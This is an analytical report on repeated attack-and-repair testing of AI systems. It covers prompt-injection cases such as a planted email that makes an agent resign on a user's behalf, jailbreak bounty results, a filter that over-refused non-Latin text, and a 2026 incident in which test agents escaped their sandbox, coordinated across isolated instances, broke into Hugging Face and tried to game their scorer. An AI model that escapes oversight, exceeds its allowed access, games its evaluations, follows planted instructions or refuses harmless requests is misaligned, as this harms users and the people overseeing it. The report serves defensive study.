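Excessive refusals can come from a small oversight in the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that checks users' requests before they reach a language model. In an early version, the developers translated harmful examples into other languages but didn't translate the harmless ones. The filter learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by translating both kinds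 of example.

They also pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so that the filter has to learn the difference in intent. Amazon uses its automated attack software to look for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. After each repair to the email assistant, the developer should likewise test whether it still summarizes a message that merely mentions passwords, or an article about email fraud.

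### Keeping old attacks without training to the test

Amazon keeps internal test sets as a regression suite and updates them with what its red teams find. Amazon says it does this to stop old failures from returning and to avoid overfitting, where a model does well on familiar tests without becoming safer in general.

The attacks that are most useful for training a model are also useful for testing it. If developers use the same attacks for both, even with a few words changed, the model may get a perfect score only because it has memorized them.

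*HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this by grouping each request with its harmless counterpart, rewordings and translations, then assigning the whole group to either training or testing. The developer of the email assistant could do the same with attacks. A high score on unseen groups would be better evidence that the model has learned something general, though new adaptive attacks would be a harder test.

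Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through break-fix cycles, which are repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend continuing until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. They note that a repair may introduce new risks, which is a good reason to attack again after every repair instead of only checking that the old attack fails. They don't expect the work ever to be complete, but aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

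### How long does a flaw stay open?

A simple calculation shows how test frequency, thoroughness and repair time combine. Suppose a new flaw appears at a random moment, the red team tests every T days, and each test independently has probability d of finding the flaw. Once the team finds it, repairs take r days.

The flaw waits T/2 days on average for the first test. It takes 1/d tests on average to find it, so there are 1/d − 1 further intervals of T days. Adding the repair time gives

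mean exposure = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) + r = T(1/d − 1/2) + r

If each test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and the repair takes a week, then d = 0.5 and r = 7. With a test every 90 days, the mean exposure is 90 × 1.5 + 7 = 142 days. With weekly tests, it is 7 × 1.5 + 7 = 17.5 days. Repair accounts for about 5% of the total with quarterly tests but 40% with weekly ones, so a team that tests more often soon needs to speed up its repairs too.

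The comparison favors weekly testing because it assumes that each weekly test is as thorough as a quarterly one, which means about 13 times as much work. If the team instead spread the effort of one quarterly test evenly over the quarter, each weekly test would have about a 5% chance of finding the flaw, and the mean exposure would be about 137 days, only five days less than with quarterly testing. Most of the gain in the first comparison comes from searching more, and automation matters largely because it makes the extra searching practical.

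The flaws that remain after several rounds are also likely to be hard to find. If half of all flaws have a 90% chance of being found in each test and the other half have a 10% chance, the average is still 50%. But the mean exposure under weekly testing rises from 17.5 days to about 42, because the hard-to-find flaws go undetected for so long.

Rerunning a static test set breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a fixed list of attacks can reveal half of all flaws. If the first run after a flaw appears misses it, every later run will miss it too. Four tests with new, independent attacks each time would leave about 6% of flaws undiscovered, while repeating the same list leaves 50% no matter how many times it is run. The mean exposure then has no limit, unless an outsider reports the flaw or an attacker uses it. Running the list every day instead of every week would find the flaws it covers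 a few days sooner but would still miss the rest.

Repeating the same attacks can still catch an occasional failure or an old flaw that an update has reintroduced. But to get the benefit of frequent testing, a team has to find new attacks. The following programmes do this in different ways.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent.

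The process works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a piece of text with a hidden instruction, for example in an email that the agent will read.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would respond, and returns a record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the record, revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary, before choosing a final version.
4. OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still work.
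5. Its staff use the same attacks to improve the monitoring, instructions and other safeguards around the agent.

In one attack the system found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that some attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In response to one new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users.

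OpenAI also feeds attacks seen in real use into the loop. Its automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning, which shows why an attempt failed. But an attacker trained to exploit one simulator may miss attacks that depend on how real people and websites behave. An attacker built from a company's own models might also share some of the agent's blind spots, so this programme supplements human testers rather than replacing them.

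OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how much harder the agent became to attack. The account is still good evidence that the loop found real weaknesses and led to a repair. OpenAI thinks nobody is likely to solve prompt injection completely, and it advises users to limit the accounts the agent can reach, check actions before confirming them, and give narrow instructions.

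### CART uses each result to choose the next test

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system from Microsoft Research. A language model called the Challenger writes a test, the Target responds, and a third model, the Judge, decides whether the response failed. The system records the result and uses it to choose the next test. The Target can be a chatbot or an agent with imitation tools, which record the agent's actions without carrying them out.

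CART first tries each of 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection, false claims and excessive refusal. After that it has to balance known weaknesses against categories it has hardly tested. It does this with a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and selects the category with the highest number. The average of this distribution is (f + 1)/(n + 2). A category with 5 failures in 10 tests has an average of 0.5, so it often wins. One with no failures in 10 tests has an average of about 0.08 and seldom does. An untested category also has an average of 0.5, with its draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it still gets attention. CART mixes this method with other rules, including regular use of cases from published collections.

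A separate rule requires the Challenger to vary features such as the setting, language or format, and to record what it changed, so that the system doesn't repeat one successful test in slightly different words. In one run of 99 tests, the initial scan of 12 tests found no failures, and the thirteenth test found one. CART used 58 of the 87 tests after the scan on the two weakest categories.

The system ranks failures with a weighted score. Severity counts for 35%, the extent of possible damage for 25%, and reproducibility and the Judge's confidence for 20% each. All four use a five-point scale, with confidence converted from a fraction, so 90% becomes 4.5. Suppose a leak of private mail scores 5 for severity, 4 for extent and 3 for reproducibility, and the Judge is 90% confident. The total is 1.75 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 4.25, just above the 4.2 needed for the highest priority. If the Judge were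 only 80% confident, the total would be 4.15 and the leak would drop to second priority. The scores help sort a long list, but a person should review anything near a boundary.

To compare CART with a static test set, the researchers used Kimi K2.6 as the Target and tried seven models in each of the other two roles. When they replayed stored prompts, the Judges marked between 0% and 5.5% of responses as failures. In the 49 adaptive runs, the failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The difference was largest in tests of agents, where replay found almost no failures and CART found a substantial number in every model tested.

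These percentages depend on how the tests are distributed. If two of 12 categories fail half the time and the other ten never fail, a tester who spreads tests evenly will see a failure rate of about 8%. One who puts two thirds of the tests into the weak categories will see 33%, without having found any new kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues accept that their figures describe what the search found and don't estimate how often failures occur in use. The 77% is also not a jailbreak rate, because they count false claims and overconfidence as failures. In the set of cases used for the comparison, the search spent most of its tests on such problems, while prompt injection had a low failure rate.

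The experiment still gives good reason to think that replay missed real weaknesses, because prompts that Kimi had handled safely led to failures when the Challenger changed their context. It doesn't show how much learning from earlier results contributed to the gain. To test that, the researchers would need to compare CART with software that randomly varies the same prompts, using the same number of tests. They also report no confidence intervals.

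### How far can CART's judges be trusted?

The choice of Judge greatly affected the failure rate in some runs. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Each verdict influenced the next test, so the two Judges assessed different responses, and the gap reflects both their strictness and the tests their verdicts led to. A developer who changed both the product and the Judge between rounds could therefore see a large improvement that had little to do with the product.

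Across 49 runs, the choice of Challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of Judge for about 6%. The remaining 20% came from the particular pairing or from chance, which can't be separated because the researchers ran each pairing only once. GPT-5.5 found the most failures as a Challenger, averaging 58%, compared with 13% to 26% for the other models. A team with a small budget would probably gain more from a better Challenger than from a better Judge, as long as the Judge is adequate.

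To check the verdicts, six other models reviewed 282 cases from a run in which Kimi filled all three roles. The reviewers agreed with the original pass or fail decision 98.9% of the time and accepted the whole judgment, including its reasoning and evidence, 97.5% of the time. Acceptance of the whole judgment fell to 89.7% for cases about whether a model had expressed the right degree of uncertainty.

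High agreement among language models is useful, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because the models may share mistakes and no person checked a sample of the verdicts. After making their own assessments, the reviewers also saw Kimi's original judgment, which may have influenced their final answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the Judge fixed when comparing products, and using human judges or multiple judges for claims about a product's safety.

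CART can show a developer where to look for problems, and its records can supply a regression suite, but the developer still has to fix the Target and test it again.

### HaloGuard's seven-day cycles

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly competition that Astroware AI uses to look for new attacks on its filter, HaloGuard. For four days, participants can attack an agent protected by the filter, which isn't changed during that time. Over the next three days, the developers select the successful attacks and retrain the filter on them. The next competition uses the new version.

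Each week, participants earn more for attacks that are effective and new, and software removes submissions that are too similar to others. Several automated judges score attacks that aim to make the agent produce harmful content. Other attacks aim to make the agent reveal secrets, such as passwords, that the organisers have planted. For these, software checks whether the exact secret appears in the answer, because an attacker might persuade a language model to accept a fake. The organisers also ban attacks on the judges.

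Paying for new attacks addresses the main weakness of static tests, but the competition still covers only attacks that its rules allow. Participants must write in English, although some disguised forms are accepted. The filter is supposed to work in 46 languages, so the competition could miss a weakness in Hindi in every round.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) extends the competition to a system with two filters, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. The developers assign each successful attack to the filter that should have stopped it. A recognizably harmful request becomes training material for the first filter, while a harmful answer to a request that looked acceptable becomes training material for the second. This rule determines which filter to fix, which is often unclear when several safeguards fail together.

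For the second filter, the developers pair each harmful answer with a safe answer to the same request. They do this because a version trained without such pairs tended to judge the request and ignore the answer. That was the main reason it handled only 13.9% of 332 pairs correctly in earlier tests. Training it on a successful attack alone could have made the problem worse by teaching it to block the topic.

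Later training with paired answers, and some averaging with the original version, reduced the share of safe answers that the filter wrongly flagged from 23.0% to 14.3% on six English test sets. The filter still missed 19.5% of harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues don't attribute these improvements to the weekly competition. *HaloGuard 1.0* had deferred running the competition long enough to publish a curve of the filter's resistance across versions. Without that curve, the seven-day schedule shows how often the developers retrain the filter but not whether it is getting harder to beat.

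## Does repeated attack and repair make AI systems harder to break?

Several AI systems have become harder to break after rounds of attack and repair. In one set of tests, Google DeepMind cut the average success rate of attacks on Gemini from about 89% to 42%. Anthropic's filters against questions about weapons now refuse far less traffic and cost far less to run than earlier versions, and they probably let fewer serious attacks through. But by the end of 2025, the UK government's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried. Nobody has run an experiment that separates the effect of repetition from the effects of other changes between versions.

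### Gemini before and after training on attacks

Google DeepMind has run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Shi and colleagues give detailed results for the Flash editions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The attacker again tries to obtain a passport number, and can plant text in a calendar invitation as well as an email. Developing a highly successful message against an unprotected Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10, and in every setting at least one method produced a message that worked in over 70% of the test conversations.

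The team then used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5, combining fine-tuning on thousands of successful attacks with reinforcement learning. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the training also helped with a tool it hadn't covered.

The team attacked both versions with three automated methods. TAP and actor-critic use language models to write and revise attacks in ordinary sentences. Beam search adds random fragments of text to a plain request and keeps the fragments that help. The figures below show the share of test conversations in which the best single message extracted the passport number.

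| Tool and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but an attacker would use whichever method works best. With the best method, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. So the training gave almost no protection against an attacker who used TAP on a tool left out of the training, although its protection against the other two methods did carry over to such a tool.

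The attacker's effort didn't rise consistently either. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best calendar message against Gemini 2.0 but only 2,160 against Gemini 2.5. For actor-critic attacks on email, the number rose from 540 to 1,560. These counts are hard to compare because the best message against the newer model was usually less effective.

Before running new attacks, the team tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues point out that stopping there would have led them to overestimate the new model's security. The old attacks covered different tools from those in the table, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but a regression suite alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more secure than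 the 94.6% result does.

The researchers also tried defences outside the model. One of the most effective was a warning, placed after the outside text, not to reveal the user's private information. They tested it with TAP and the calendar tool, using attacks that adapted to the defence.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

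In this test, a few sentences of warning helped far more than the training did. This comparison slightly overstates the warning's advantage, because a warning of this kind also gets in the way when a user does want to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues think the warning is probably too closely fitted to their simple scenario, in which the attacker needs the model to take only one extra action.

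The training didn't obviously make Gemini less capable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public ranking when it came out. But while Gemini's general abilities improved dramatically from early 2024 onwards, its resistance to planted instructions did not improve as much. Some versions were easier to attack than their predecessors, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

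This makes the comparison between 2.0 and 2.5 harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 was trained on attacks, but it was also a much more capable model, and Shi and colleagues think its greater ability probably made the two attack methods that use ordinary sentences more effective. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests. But the researchers used the same methods to generate the training and test attacks, and they say they can't quantify the protection against other methods.

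### Anthropic's filters, from prototype to production

Anthropic has published a longer series of results on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write rules describing permitted and forbidden content, and a language model uses the rules to produce training examples. To cover a new threat, they can revise the rules and generate new examples.

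Anthropic mainly worries about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. It reasons that making a weapon takes many steps, and that someone without expertise needs reliable, detailed help with almost all of them.

The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper describes the first test, a two-month contest with bounties of up to $15,000. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept showing the user text after the filter had flagged it. Red teams therefore have good reason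 to attack the whole product, not just the filter.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Attackers did find such methods. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the usual detail. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful person got answers to six by combining several reports.

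Anthropic replies with a simple model of a long task. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten steps of a ten-step task is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model is reasonable for a complete beginner, but it underestimates the chance of success for someone who already knows some of the steps or can look them up, so Willison's objection seems right for that person.

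The prototype refused too much traffic to be usable, so Anthropic built a second version with smaller filters and many more examples of harmless content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without filters.

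In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by the filters, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

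The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader quickly told people whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters when it found a weakness. The challenge therefore shows how long one fixed version lasted, but gives little evidence about how well continuous repair would have worked.

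### What changed in the 2026 version

Later testing found two more kinds of attack, which exploited the use of separate filters for the user's request and the model's answer. According to the 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic first replaced the pair with a joint filter that reads the answer together with the request. This raised computing costs by half, so Anthropic then added a smaller filter that screens conversations first and passes only suspicious ones to the larger filter.

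In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple calculation on the internal activity of the model that is writing the answer. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores.

Anthropic ran bounty contests on all four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Figures in the cost column are relative to the separate filters, which are set at 100.

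| Design | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the separate filters, after 27 hours of work on average, and one for the joint filter, after 100 hours. They found none for either two-stage design. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced one serious but incomplete jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

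The large fall in the jailbreak rate is based on very few events. If the final version were as weak as the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Combining the three later designs gives better evidence. They had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, where the separate filters' rate would have produced about 19. So the newer designs are probably harder to break than the separate filters, but there is no good evidence yet that the last one is harder to break than the two before it.

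Anthropic also changed which Claude models the filters protected, and it changed the questions and bounties before the third contest. It doesn't think the choice of protected model matters much, because its earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the filter. A bigger problem is that bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the third design, but expert attackers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure against the final version is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

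The savings in compute are much more certain. The final version uses about one fortieth as much compute as the joint filter and about one twenty-ninth as much as the separate ones. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025, and some of those requests were presumably ones it should refuse. A developer can run a filter like this all the time, which was not feasible with the prototype because of its 44% refusal rate.

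### How long does an expert need?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute had found one for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

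Leading AI systems took longer to jailbreak in at least one comparison. AISI tested two of them, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known method still worked. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different developers. It attributes the general improvement partly to attack and repair, in the form of more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks, and partly to better safety training and extra monitoring.

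Progress was also uneven. AISI found it much easier to get past safeguards on subjects other than biology, and some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports jailbreak times of about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

The 2026 results don't show a clear rise since then. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent, AISI found universal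 jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, some within hours, and expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

These times can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because hacking has many more legitimate uses and is harder to block. Attackers are also improving. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with a tool like that might break a much stronger system in the same six hours. Defences could therefore improve while the time experts need to break them stays the same, which would still be a problem for the developer.

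FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares four models by estimating how much money, rather than time, an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers tested the models under identical conditions, using a toolkit that automatically combines known types of jailbreak.

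- For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found none, and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000.
- For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300.
- For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field they tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone.

GPT-5.6 did very well against FAR.AI's cheap, mostly automated attacks, though AISI's experts had broken it in every round before launch. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI repaired the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test. But FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, and it found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Repeated attack and repair may well work best against people who rely on known methods and still let patient experts through.

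### What outside testers and contests add

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeated access to their systems as development continued. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in OpenAI's policies or filters. CAISI looked for security flaws in OpenAI's agents, including ChatGPT Agent. The testers attacked whole products as well as the underlying models. OpenAI used AISI's universal jailbreaks to check whether its improved monitoring worked.

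Anthropic had both institutes attack various versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, according to the 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Outside testers found flaws that the companies' own staff had missed, and the companies fixed at least some of them. However, a dozen reports could mean that the product was weak or that the testers were thorough. To measure progress, we would need to know how serious each flaw was and how much harder it was to find than the one before.

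*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public contest held that year on an online platform called Gray Swan Arena. Participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules in realistic settings. One participant got an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The organisers kept adding successful attacks to public test sets and updated the rankings as the contest went on.

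AISI used attacks from this contest to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared each model's score on a difficult science test with the attacks' average success rate against that model. The relationship was very weak, with test scores accounting for about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). This agrees with what Google DeepMind saw in successive versions of Gemini, and AISI's comparison covers more models.

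AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. This is plausible and would also explain the gap between $58 and $14,000. But a weak relationship between robustness and ability doesn't show that effort is the cause, and outsiders usually can't see how much effort each company made.

### OpenAI's figures for its newest models

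OpenAI gave no success rates for Atlas, but it has released some figures for newer models. The GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a processor used for AI. OpenAI says it will continue the search while the model is in use, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the weakness and tests again.

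On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests about hacking, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques.

This is a large improvement, but if many of the test requests were jailbreaks found for earlier models, new attacks on Astra would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time. The comparison would then resemble the one in which the success rate of old attacks on Gemini fell from 92% to 18%. The figures also measure only the model's refusals, without the filters around it, so they don't give the success rate against the finished product.

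### Did the repetition cause the improvement?

To test whether continuous red teaming works better than one-off testing, a developer could take two copies of the same model and spend the same number of hours attacking and repairing each. One copy would get all of that work in a single round before release, and the other in several rounds. People who had worked on neither copy would then attack both, and the developer would compare how long they took to break each copy and how often each refused harmless requests. No controlled trial like this has compared the two approaches.

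In every available comparison, the developer changed something besides the number of rounds of attack and repair. Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0. Anthropic changed the structure of its filters and the models it built them from. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added filters that read the model's internal activity, while also improving protection against jailbreaks found by automated red teaming. Any of these changes might have made the system harder to break without extra rounds of attacks.

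Most of the figures also come from the companies that sell the systems. These companies choose the tests and decide which results to publish, and a company whose new model was easier to break would have little reason to publicize that. The Gemini report is more convincing than most because it includes the 94.6% result. AISI and FAR.AI are independent of the developers, but they mostly compare different products at one time, or two unnamed systems, and neither follows one product through many repairs.

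Some narrower claims are well supported. Later rounds find serious flaws that earlier rounds missed, as AISI's repeated success with GPT-5.6 shows. Repairs stop many of the attacks that prompted them, and the Gemini results show that they can stop some newly developed attacks too. It is still unknown whether ten small rounds do more good than one large round with the same budget.

Repeated testing has one advantage that is clear without a trial: it can cover new attack techniques. No amount of testing in 2025 would have covered the technique that AISI announced in February 2026, so a developer who wants protection against it has to test again.

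### Is repair an endless chase?

A critic could accept all of this and still think developers are wasting their time, because attacks can be worded in endless ways and each repair removes a few of them without fixing the underlying weakness. Shi and colleagues accept much of this premise. They write that nobody can list all possible attacks, and that the academic consensus is that training alone can't fully solve the problem. The history of GPT-5.6 also fits, since AISI expected more jailbreaks of the kind OpenAI had just fixed. The critic would spend the money on structural limits such as CaMeL, which hold even when the model is fooled.

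The usual reply is that an imperfect defence can still reduce harm, because many attackers give up when an attack takes too much time, money or skill. AISI applies a similar argument to whole societies. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so sooner or later someone will offer that ability without safeguards. Strong safeguards on today's best models delay that moment, giving governments and companies time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

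I think both sides are right about different attackers, and the email assistant shows why.

Suppose a thief spends $1,000 developing one message and sends it to 100,000 users. If it works on 6.2% of them, the thief gets 6,200 passport numbers for about 16 cents each. If the message cost $14,000 to develop, each number would cost about $2.26, which is unlikely to deter a thief who can sell them for more. In this case, the higher cost helps only if the AI developer also notices the message and blocks it before it reaches many users.

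Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, by contrast, may have no expertise in jailbreaking and can't spread the effort over thousands of victims. It took specialists seven hours in AISI's test, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Repeated failures also give the developer more chances to notice the account and close it. Making jailbreaks harder could therefore prevent a good deal of harm from this kind of attacker, even though an expert can still get through.

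The benefit is smaller if the attacker can use another model. When one system costs over $14,000 to break and another costs $58, a sensible attacker will choose the second, provided it is capable enough. Until other developers catch up, Anthropic's and OpenAI's work therefore protects the public less than their own results suggest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is optimistic about other developers catching up, because every weakness it found belongs to a known type with an existing defence, but developers can't repair copies of a model that others have already downloaded from published weights.

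Developers can also combine repair with redesign. Anthropic built its joint filter because attackers had shown that judging requests and answers separately was a mistake, which patches would not have corrected. Similarly, if a red team finds a third way in one month to make the email assistant forward private mail, restricting the assistant's sending tool is probably better than another round of training.

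## What did the 2026 escapes from AI test environments show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had isolated the tests, but the isolation depended on a shared service that agents had already broken into once. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that earlier break-in. Over the next four months, it rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. The incident is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did important security work late. It is less clear that doing the work earlier would have been enough, because another model got out in September, after much of the rebuilding.

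### From the first warnings to the breach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

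The agents had no direct connection to the internet. They got software packages from an internal service, which OpenAI ran partly so that agents wouldn't have to contact outside suppliers. The service was a security measure, but many agents shared the same login. The trouble began during ordinary training, two months before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the shared service, asking other agents for a missing file |
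| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. An internal team notices some of this activity at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents takes the service down. Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, then rebuild the service and block the known routes |
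| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect the breach with its own agents. It stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach |

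The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

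### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

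No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators had far more material than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

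The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes. OpenAI's claims about how well its fixes work deserve more caution.

### Safeguards before and after July

| Area | In place before the breach | What was missing | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No direct internet access for these tests | Protection against indirect routes | Separate controls around each sandbox and around the whole group of machines |
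| Shared services | One internal source of software packages | Separation between the agents using it | Removal of the package service, and tighter limits on the services that remain |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, and monitoring of models' reasoning in some uses | Monitoring of reasoning in these tests | Monitoring of all training and evaluation in which capable models use tools |
| Response | On-call staff who could investigate an alert | A clear rule for stopping a test | An expected pause if staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes |
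| Training | Repairs for known kinds of cheating | Early detection of cheating that was becoming more common | More training against unsafe behaviour, with set thresholds for intervening |

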